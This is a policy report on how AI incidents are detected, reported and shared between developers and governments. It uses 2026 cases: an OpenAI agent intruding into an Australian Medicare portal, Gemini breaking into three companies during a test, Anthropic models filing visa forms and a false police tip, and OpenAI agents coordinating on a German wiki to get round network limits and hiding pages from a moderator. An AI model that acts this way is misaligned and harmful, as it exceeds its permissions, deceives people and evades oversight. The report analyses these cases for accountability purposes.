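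But it cannot add events that national law does not cover. Disruption of a hospital would fit the OECD's category of harm to critical infrastructure, but in California it is probably not reportable unless someone is injured. Even if both governments used identical forms, C's database would contain the intrusion and California's would not, so an analyst comparing the totals could wrongly conclude that incidents were rarer in California. A model that deceived its developer without causing harm, on the other hand, could be reportable in California but would not count as an incident under the OECD definition.

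Classifying incidents after they are collected causes similar problems. Sidhu and colleagues note that some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. It is often useful to record both the cause, such as a planted instruction, and the harm, such as a cancelled surgery. But counts are comparable only if everyone applies the same scheme to the same kinds of event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several schemes, none of which has been applied to all its records.

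A small group of governments would gain more from agreeing on a few shared fields than from a perfect taxonomy. If reports included a common case number, the time of the event, the model involved and the affected network, two offices could recognise that they were looking at the same intrusion before agreeing on its category. They would still need permission to exchange the reports.

### What an auditor would have to certify

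Reporting rules depend on the developer to recognise and disclose an incident. An audit could test whether it does so, but only if the auditor has a clear claim or standard to check.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes audit commitments but leaves much of this unsettled. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they committed to "four layers of controls and audits" to ensure their models act as intended. The layers include internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board. The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding".

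"Acting as intended" is difficult to certify. The developer in the hospital case intended the agent to collect drug-dose figures, and it may have done so very well, but it also broke into a hospital. One auditor might judge the model against its assigned task and pass it, while another might apply a rule against unauthorised access and fail it. Both could accurately describe their work as an audit under the accord. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may add the missing criteria later. Until then, a statement that a company passed an external audit means little unless the auditor publishes the standard used, the systems examined and the period covered.

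California and New York instead have developers write their own standard. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither provision requires an independent audit of the whole company. A developer could apparently satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that outsiders had little or no involvement.

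The developer's own promises, however, have legal consequences. If its framework commits it to an outside review before every release and it skips one, the attorney general can seek a penalty for failure to follow the framework. An auditor could certify compliance with a promise that specific. But the developer can later remove the promise. In both states it must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, which lets readers see the change but gives them no right to stop it.

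Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe each redaction, explain why they made it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The unredacted version gives a later investigator something to check, but keeping it does not preserve the agent's run logs.

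The EU is stricter about evaluation than the other jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study. They found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to have their models evaluated or their claims verified, and the European AI Office was unusual among evaluation bodies in having the power to act on its findings. An outside evaluator without that power can warn a government that a model is dangerous, but the government needs some other authority to act.

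### What the texts leave unknown

A law can show that a developer had to send a report by a certain date, but not whether the developer sent it. Schwab and colleagues note a similar limit in their own data. They recorded whether a provision names a way to detect violations, but had no measure of whether anyone uses it or how well it works.

California's emergency office must begin annual public reports on 1 January 2027, and New York's office a year later. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents they have reviewed, without details that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or national security. If California's first report lists no incidents, that could mean that no qualifying incident occurred, that developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or that someone broke the law and nobody found out. A total of ten would also be hard to interpret,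 because the developers that file may be the ones with better monitoring or more cautious lawyers. Measuring compliance would require a list of incidents from another source and access to the confidential reports, to see which incidents are missing.

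## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection, notification and silence

There is no independent list of incidents to compare with the official reports. But several cases became public in 2026 through press reports, outside researchers and the companies' own reviews, and their dates are known well enough to measure how long each step took.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party heard from developer | Public heard | Event to public |
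|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic models' US visa applications | August 2025 (19), May 2026 (1) | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October | Over 13 months for the first 19 |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |
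| Gemini in three companies' systems | May 2026 | Late July | Date unpublished | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki | From 24 May 2026 | Weeks before the public | No notice reported | 4 September | 103 days |

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

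OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion by Australian dates. Most reports give dates that make it 84 days, because they use the US date of the intrusion, 18 June. The email went to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public and lay unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. They told the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

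Services Australia had a chance to find the intrusion itself. According to OpenAI's email, the model had run commands on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It had also read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. Unusual commands and an unexplained file are traces a server's owner can look for, provided the server logged them. Staff noticed nothing for twelve weeks, then took four days to confirm the weakness once they were told where to look.

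As with the invented hospital, though, even perfect server logs would have recorded the intrusion but not its cause. Only OpenAI's records could show that an AI agent was responsible, what task it had, and that it had just tried another Australian agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had identified activity involving "several Australian government websites and services". No single agency could have established that from its own records.

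OpenAI also reported that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the evidence so far pointed to no wider compromise of the network. Both statements depend on what the logs recorded. The agent's transcript should list the commands it sent, so OpenAI is in a good position to make its claim. But Australia can confirm that claim only by comparing the transcript with its own server records. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence.

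### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic found its own cases by rereading old transcripts. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. The applications were incomplete, so the department never processed them. In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test on randomly selected websites and reached one that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

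A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it. The filter worked as a safeguard, but the police learned nothing from it, because an anonymous message in a spam folder looks the same whether a prankster or a language model wrote it. The visa office was in much the same position with its incomplete forms. Both organisations had the complete text of what the model sent, but had no reason to connect it with an AI company. Only Anthropic could make that connection, and it took 72 days to find the police tip and another nine to report it. The police department called the delay unacceptable in a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

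The first visa applications were more than a year old when Anthropic found them. The company had evidently kept its test transcripts far longer than the 30 days it stored customers' inputs and outputs by default. Without those transcripts, the 19 forms would probably still have looked like applications that somebody had failed to finish.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* explains that Anthropic's report left out the names of the organisations involved, at the request of some of them. The public knows about the Philadelphia case because the police issued a press release, and about the visa forms because the State Department confirmed them. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for a tip nobody read, but a less clumsy tip might have passed the filter. Anthropic would then have had to judge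 its impact without seeing what detectives did with it.

### Gemini and the contractor

In the Gemini case, a third company held the first evidence. Google had hired the security firm Irregular to test how well its Gemini model could break into simulated networks. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the simulated target happened to share its name with a real business. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in May Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's real network. In two other tests, it found login details that had leaked into public online repositories and used them to enter the systems of two more companies.

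Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, after the news that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear from the accounts whether Irregular noticed the intrusions in May and waited, or found them only when it looked back after the OpenAI incident made the news. Google confirmed the case on 18 September, when the Journal asked about it. By then Google had told the three businesses and federal authorities, but it has not published when.

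The business whose password Gemini guessed had a fair chance of noticing the intrusion, because guessing leaves a series of failed logins. The other two businesses had a much poorer chance, because a login with a valid password looks like an employee at work. Even a suspicious administrator would have thought of an ordinary criminal before a misconfigured test of a Google model.

Google's reason for staying quiet was that the model had done no damage. It said that Gemini disconnected after identifying the systems as real, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to look for weaknesses and report them. The comparison is strained because these three businesses had invited no one. It holds up better in that the businesses did eventually get a report. But other companies with passwords in public repositories would have benefited from hearing in July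 that AI agents look for them there.

Silence was a choice rather than an industry habit, since OpenAI had published an account of its models reaching the public internet during outside cyber tests, including one run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* notes that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Irregular was therefore in a position to see a fault recurring across four developers, while each developer could see only its own tests. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the Gemini breaches to the testing partner's misconfiguration, which gave Irregular the most to lose by pointing out a pattern it was best placed to spot.

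### The wiki, and whose agents they were

In the summer of 2026, DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers, received more than 15,000 edits, compared with about 20 in the previous decade. The edits came from AI agents that were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. *Mai mulţi agenţi AI autonomi au folosit un site "wiki" public*, a Romanian news report from DCNews, reports that the agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, succeeded on DSEWiki on 24 May, and from 16 June used it on a large scale to swap answers to their assigned tasks and ways around their network restrictions.

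The activity was easy to detect but hard to attribute to anyone. A moderator noticed it and began deleting pages in June. Agents then created backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ", apparently so that an alphabetical clean-up would reach them last. The moderator could see usernames and edits but had no way to look up whose agents they were.

Four researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, found the wiki in late August while searching the web for stray agents. Their account, published on 4 September, remains the original source for the case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They had several kinds of evidence for a link to OpenAI, some stronger than others.

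Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, citing Reuters, reports that about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher". That is weak evidence, since anybody can type a username. Some 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but many others use it too, and an impostor could have rented machines there. The wiki also received visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) adds that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after those visits, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. The visits and their timing are stronger evidence, because an impostor would have struggled to arrange them.

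The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably been running the agents internally. They called their analysis preliminary because they had only what the agents had left on a public site and none of OpenAI's data. The attribution was therefore unconfirmed when the story appeared, and OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen.

The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats the company's role as settled. The inference from public traces had been correct, but it could not establish whether the agents were in training or being tested, or what OpenAI knew and when. Reuters reported that company officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI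 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's explanation for its silence. The company said it had considered the wiki a case of misalignment (AI behaviour its developers did not intend) similar to others it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases when they don't look like security incidents. OpenAI has a point. The Next Web observes that the EU's code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents fits neither very well. But however the incident was classified, a short message from OpenAI would have explained the problem to the moderator who spent June deleting pages.

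On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI chose which cases to report, so readers cannot infer from these six how many there were.

Outsiders kept finding more incidents. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had traced agents seemingly built by OpenAI to 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding new ones well beyond the wiki. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions that the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported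 that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, stresses that the site's operator, not OpenAI, detected this.

In most of these cases, volunteers found agents on sites that anyone can read and whose edit histories are public, which limits what can be learned from the discoveries. Volunteers could not have found the Medicare intrusion this way, because the traces were on a government server and in OpenAI's files.

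### Why detection is slow

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing past agent runs and found the Medicare intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters the review involved sifting through 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of evaluation and training runs.

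A thousand machines that each read a gigabyte per second would get through 50 petabytes in about 14 hours. Identifying the break-ins is harder, because they are rare and harmless runs can resemble them. As an invented example, suppose a billion runs contain 100 break-ins, and an automatic filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000. The filter produces about 10,000 false alarms along with the 90 real cases. If a person needs half an hour to judge each flagged run, the work takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for 50 people. Reviewers must also work out whose website each real case touched and whether the agent had permission to be there.

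This explains weeks of the delay in the Medicare case, but not all of it. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) dates the company's first admission of its role in the Hugging Face attack to 21 July. About 32 of the 83 days had passed by then, and the retrospective review was not yet under way. The search took roughly the next 22 days. The last 29 came after OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, so the size of the archive explains little of that time. Lehane conceded that the company should have been "a lot faster".

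Anthropic's review shows that the order in which a company searches for incidents can also delay their discovery. According to the company's account, quoted by PJ Media, it started in July with cybersecurity tests, where it looked for incidents as serious as those it had reported in the summer. It later broadened the search to less severe cases and to tests in which the models were meant to have internet access. Starting with the worst cases is sensible, but it means that a false police tip is found late, even if the police would have wanted to know quickly.

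The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's search, and Anthropic's review and Irregular's report to Google date from the same month. It is hard to say when, or whether, Canberra would have received its email without that attack. A check that runs while the agent is working, and raises an alarm when the agent executes commands on a third party's server, would not depend on an earlier scandal, although it would have the same problem with false alarms.

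### Notice first or analysis first

Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, which will also examine why government systems missed the breach. Australia can answer that question from its own records, but it has to rely largely on what OpenAI chooses to explain about the 29 days between the company's discovery and its email. OpenAI is now helping the government draft recommendations for a reporting protocol, and Information Age reports that the case has put Labor in a stronger position to pursue AI safety legislation in 2027.

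The tabled documents show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to. The public learned of it two weeks after the email arrived. A government has good reason to stay silent briefly while it is still patching a server, but during those two weeks other countries with similar portals did not know about the breach either.

On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later Lehane replied that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore at once when it was confident that an incident had occurred. He named no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

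He argued that some governments ask for a deep analysis before they hear anything, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". A vague early warning can leave a security team investigating a false alarm for days, and an agency that receives many such warnings will start to ignore them. But a warning delayed for thorough analysis may arrive after the server's logs are gone.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a company can send two messages. The first has to include only the time, the server and a request to keep the logs, and OpenAI could presumably have written it in August. The second, containing the analysis, could have followed in September. Software companies already follow settled norms for reporting vulnerabilities, which Lehane himself offered as the model, and the EU's code has a staged schedule for its signatories.

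The weak point in OpenAI's promise is the word "confident", because the company decides when it is confident and nobody outside can tell when that happens. Under that promise, OpenAI either needed 29 days in the Medicare case to become confident of something it had already documented, or it broke its own rule. Singapore could not tell which of these had happened in a case of its own. A deadline counted from the first internal record of an incident would at least give an auditor a date to check.

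### Incidents counted from the press

Most attempts to count AI incidents start from news reports, and the wiki case shows how such a count records an event. The AI Incident Database gives it a single entry, *Incident 1668*, which describes agents "apparently linked to OpenAI" and refers readers to the researchers' own investigation.

The OECD's monitor, which sorts press articles and carries AI-generated summaries, has three entries on the German wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the events to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places them in spring 2024. The agents made their first successful edit in May 2026. The third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki incident with the attack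 on Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes as unrelated. A count of the monitor's entries by year would wrongly show one agent takeover in 2023 and another in 2024.

A careful editor can fix these errors. The monitor's labels also help separate incidents from other news. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) includes an article about the controlled release of an Anthropic model, which the monitor labels "Complementary Information" because nothing had gone wrong. Anyone who uses the labels to count incidents will leave that article out.

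Editing cannot add events to a press-based database if journalists never heard about them. The Gemini intrusions could not have appeared in any such database between May and mid-September, and the first visa applications were missing for more than a year. The most recent months are therefore always the least complete. Disclosures also come in batches. Companies began reviewing old transcripts in July 2026 and published results in September and October, so a chart by date of publication shows a surge in the autumn, although the events go back to August 2025.

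Anonymity also makes incidents harder to count. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them, and Google and Irregular named nobody. Anthropic's report describes a model that could not use a practice version of a government form, found the real website and submitted the form there. The report does not name the agency that received it. The State Department separately confirmed its 20 visa applications. An editor with only these two accounts cannot know whether they overlap, and risks counting one event twice or merging two events into one.

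### What silence is worth

Suppose a government has heard nothing from a developer and wants to know whether that developer's agents entered its systems last year. Suppose also that the probability was 20% before taking the silence into account, and that developers report half of such incidents. Out of 100 governments in this position, 20 would have had an incident, and 10 of those would have received a report. Of the 90 governments that heard nothing, 10 would have had an incident, so the probability given silence is 10 in 90, or about 11%.

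In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *r* the chance that the developer would have reported an incident by now, the probability after silence is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*), assuming that nobody reports incidents that didn't happen. With *p* at 20%:

| Chance that the developer would have reported by now | Probability of an incident, given silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% |
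| 90% | 2% |

Silence is reassuring only where reporting is close to certain, and *r* also depends on how much time has passed. None of the five cases shows any sign that the developer told an affected party within a month of the event. These cases probably make developers look slower than they are, because incidents that companies report promptly and quietly may never reach the press. Even so, the figure for a month of silence should be nearer the top row than the middle one. After September 2026, a government with a public statistics portal also had reason to start with a probability above 20%. If it started at 60%, the same half-reliable reporting would lower that only to 43%.

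Disclosed incidents are an even less reliable basis for comparing companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, remarks that until 18 September Google was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Google had known of one since late July. A table of disclosed incidents would have placed Google near the top for safety all summer because it had chosen not to make the lapse public.

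Better searching can also make a company look worse. If one developer has 10 incidents and finds and publishes eight, while another has 20 and publishes four, the public record will show twice as many incidents for the safer company. To correct for this, a reader would need to know how thoroughly each company searched and how many runs its agents made. OpenAI's "billions" gives a rough idea of the number of runs, but the companies have not published the data needed to calculate incident rates from their disclosures.

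The known delays are also misleading because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. Any intrusion from 2025 that is still undiscovered already has a longer delay than the Medicare case. The record shows that agents entered systems without permission and that months passed before the affected parties heard about it, but it can't be used to estimate the typical delay or how often such incidents happen.

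Statisticians can estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. Suppose outside researchers had found 20 affected websites, a developer's internal list contained 60, and 10 sites were on both. The developer's list would include half of the researchers' sites, which suggests that its 60 sites are about half of a total of 120. This estimate would probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists while quiet ones are missed by both. It would still be better than any estimate the press reports allow, but it requires the developer's list, and the researchers who found the wiki had only their own.

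## What governments share with each other and what they withhold

A developer's home government may learn of an incident long before anyone abroad does, and it has its own reasons for sharing or withholding the information. Diplomats mostly settle such questions in private, but two cases became public in September 2026. The United States restricted which models Britain's testers could see, and it agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

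### Britain loses and regains its access

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The institute lists £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release among its resources. Companies grant that access voluntarily, and most of the important companies are American.

The first interruption came with a letter of 12 June, in which the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid breaking the order. Four days later, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A peer replied that Anthropic had received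 less than 90 minutes' notice of the order.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that this was the first major model kept from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. Later that month Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the administration argued that the United States should check the systems first because the developers were American, and the companies did not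 object.

It is still unclear who withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Kommersant both attribute the exclusion to the US request, but Kommersant dates that request to late September, weeks after the model came out. Washington may have asked privately before then, or Anthropic may have acted on its own. The company has not explained its decision.

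AISI lost the chance to test the model during development as well as just before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased versions and internal security information. The researchers tried to get round early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. AISI can still find faults by testing a model after release, but by then people are already using it.

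Washington had a reasonable argument for going first. An unreleased model that is good at breaking into networks is dangerous in itself, and every extra organisation that runs it can leak it or lose control of it. A recent cyber test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) showed how this can happen. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test. The agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters, which it does to learn how criminals might misuse a model. The reasons reported for the US request did not include this incident, and American companies had similar lapses in their own tests.

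On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the short-lived restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him naming Google's Gemini 4 Argon among them. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. NDTV Profit reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether it would last, he said a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

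AISI is independent of the companies it tests, but another government can decide which models it receives. If AISI says nothing about a model, it may have tested the model and found little, found something and reported it privately, or never received the model at all. In January, when a member of parliament asked which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the British government does not give a "running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public learned from a newspaper that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1.

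A British law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. An American export order could still forbid a company to comply, but then the company could not lawfully sell the model there. Britain would lose access to the model as well as the chance to test it, a serious loss for a country that wants to use these systems.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

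On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would open a direct line to each other for AI incidents, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports, citing China's foreign ministry. The White House described the outcome similarly, but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The presidents also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the next meeting by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

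EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to notify each other swiftly of a serious incident involving their own models. He did not say within how many hours. In their public statements, neither government said what would count as an incident, who would answer a call and how quickly, or what the recipient should do with a warning.

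Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its own companies report incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

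Xi and American officials had already discussed an emergency channel near San Francisco in 2023, and delegations from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Still, the two governments agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

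*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September exchange as the countries' first AI dialogue, but it can only be the first of the current round. The failure in Switzerland matters for the new channel because each side may still suspect the other of discussing safety to gain an advantage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the countries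 should ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Neither he nor Bessent specified what would trigger the incident channel, who would staff it or how quickly they would respond, so in late November it was still little more than an agreement to create one. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

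### Why a government might keep quiet

A government may protect people by withholding an incident report. Until Services Australia fixed its statistics portal, a description of how the OpenAI agent had run commands there without a password would have helped any competent intruder do the same. A shared report has to pass through officials, contractors and mailboxes, and it could leak from any of them.

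A report can also reveal a model's capabilities. If it shows that an American model broke into a protected network unaided, a rival learns both that this is possible and which model is worth copying. According to the Los Angeles Times, a White House memo accused Chinese actors of large campaigns to reproduce American models' performance and said the copying strips away the models' security protections. If the memo is right, describing a dangerous capability too precisely could lead to a version without safeguards appearing sooner.

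Sharing details of an incident can sometimes reveal how a government found out about it. Suppose A's intelligence service has secretly tapped the network of a developer in a rival country and sees one of the developer's AI agents break into a hospital's systems in C. If A gives C the exact commands the agent used, the rival may work out where the tap is and remove it. A would then miss later incidents, perhaps worse ones. Affected governments also have secrets to protect. A government that admits its staff overlooked an intrusion for twelve weeks shows other intruders roughly how closely it watches its servers.

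Secrecy also appears easier to reverse than disclosure, since a government can release a report next month but can't take it back. This is probably the strongest argument for waiting when officials are unsure. But the hospital's logs may expire during that month and the intruder may return, so waiting keeps the government's options open partly by reducing the hospital's.

### Originator control

Governments that share secrets usually do so under originator control, which bars the recipient from passing information on without the supplier's consent. If country A tells country B in confidence that an AI agent entered a hospital's computer systems in country C, B must ask A before warning C. A can refuse, agree, or approve a shorter version that leaves out how A got the information.

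The rule makes sharing possible, because A would tell B much less if B could forward everything to its own allies, whose security A has never checked. But it leaves C, which has no part in the arrangement, at risk. B may know that the hospital is still exposed and not be allowed to say so.

Consent to release a warning gets harder to obtain as more countries contribute to it. If a warning combines material from three governments and each independently approves release 80% of the time, all three will approve only about 51% of the time. Officials can leave out material from any government that refuses, but that may be the part needed by the hospital receiving the warning.

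Originator control can also mislead the people it is meant to serve. Suppose A tells B and D about the intrusion, and both later get permission to warn C without naming their source. C may take the two matching reports as independent confirmation, although both repeat A's account, and so become more confident in that account even if it is wrong.

The rule does not cover what C discovers for itself. The hospital can give its own logs to anyone its national law allows, even if A holds a classified report about the same night.

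### One notice, field by field

Sharing information about an incident can help the victim limit the damage, help others fix the same vulnerability, and show a government that an apparent attack was an accident. How many of these benefits require dangerous detail depends on what the notice contains. Suppose A sends C the following notice about the hypothetical hospital intrusion.

| Field | Entry | Use to the hospital | Use to an attacker or rival |
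|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 26 February 2027, 02:10 to 04:35 UTC | Finds the right logs | Very little |
| Source addresses | Six rented servers in B | Finds and blocks the traffic | Little; shows where the developer rents machines |
| Way in | A named account with a leaked password | Closes the account | A working login until then |
| Damage | Files copied; scheduling database overloaded | Knows which patients to tell and what to repair | Shows which files are worth stealing |
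| Intent | Accident during a routine task; agent stopped | Can stand down some defences, if it believes this | Useful as a cover story |
| Developer and model | Named | Knows whom to ask for evidence | Shows which model can do this |
| Run log and chain of thought | Full text | Helps explain the cause | A worked example for entering other hospitals |
| How A found out | Intelligence source | Almost none | Can expose the source |
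| Request | Keep all logs; telephone this contact | Preserves evidence | None |

The time, the addresses and the request to keep logs are immediately useful to the hospital and reveal very little. The account name is dangerous only until someone at the hospital disables the account, which should take minutes. A could send these four entries to the hospital's security staff on the first day and tell the public nothing until the staff had acted. Other hospitals could then receive a version without names, advising them to change old passwords because agents try leaked ones.

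Sending the run log early is harder to justify because it may contain trade secrets and reveal a method that could work on other hospitals long after the first has changed its passwords. The hospital can also repair most of the damage without the log. Investigators will still need it to find out why the agent broke in, so A could give it to a few of them later. The intelligence source is the field most worth protecting, and the hospital has the least need for it.

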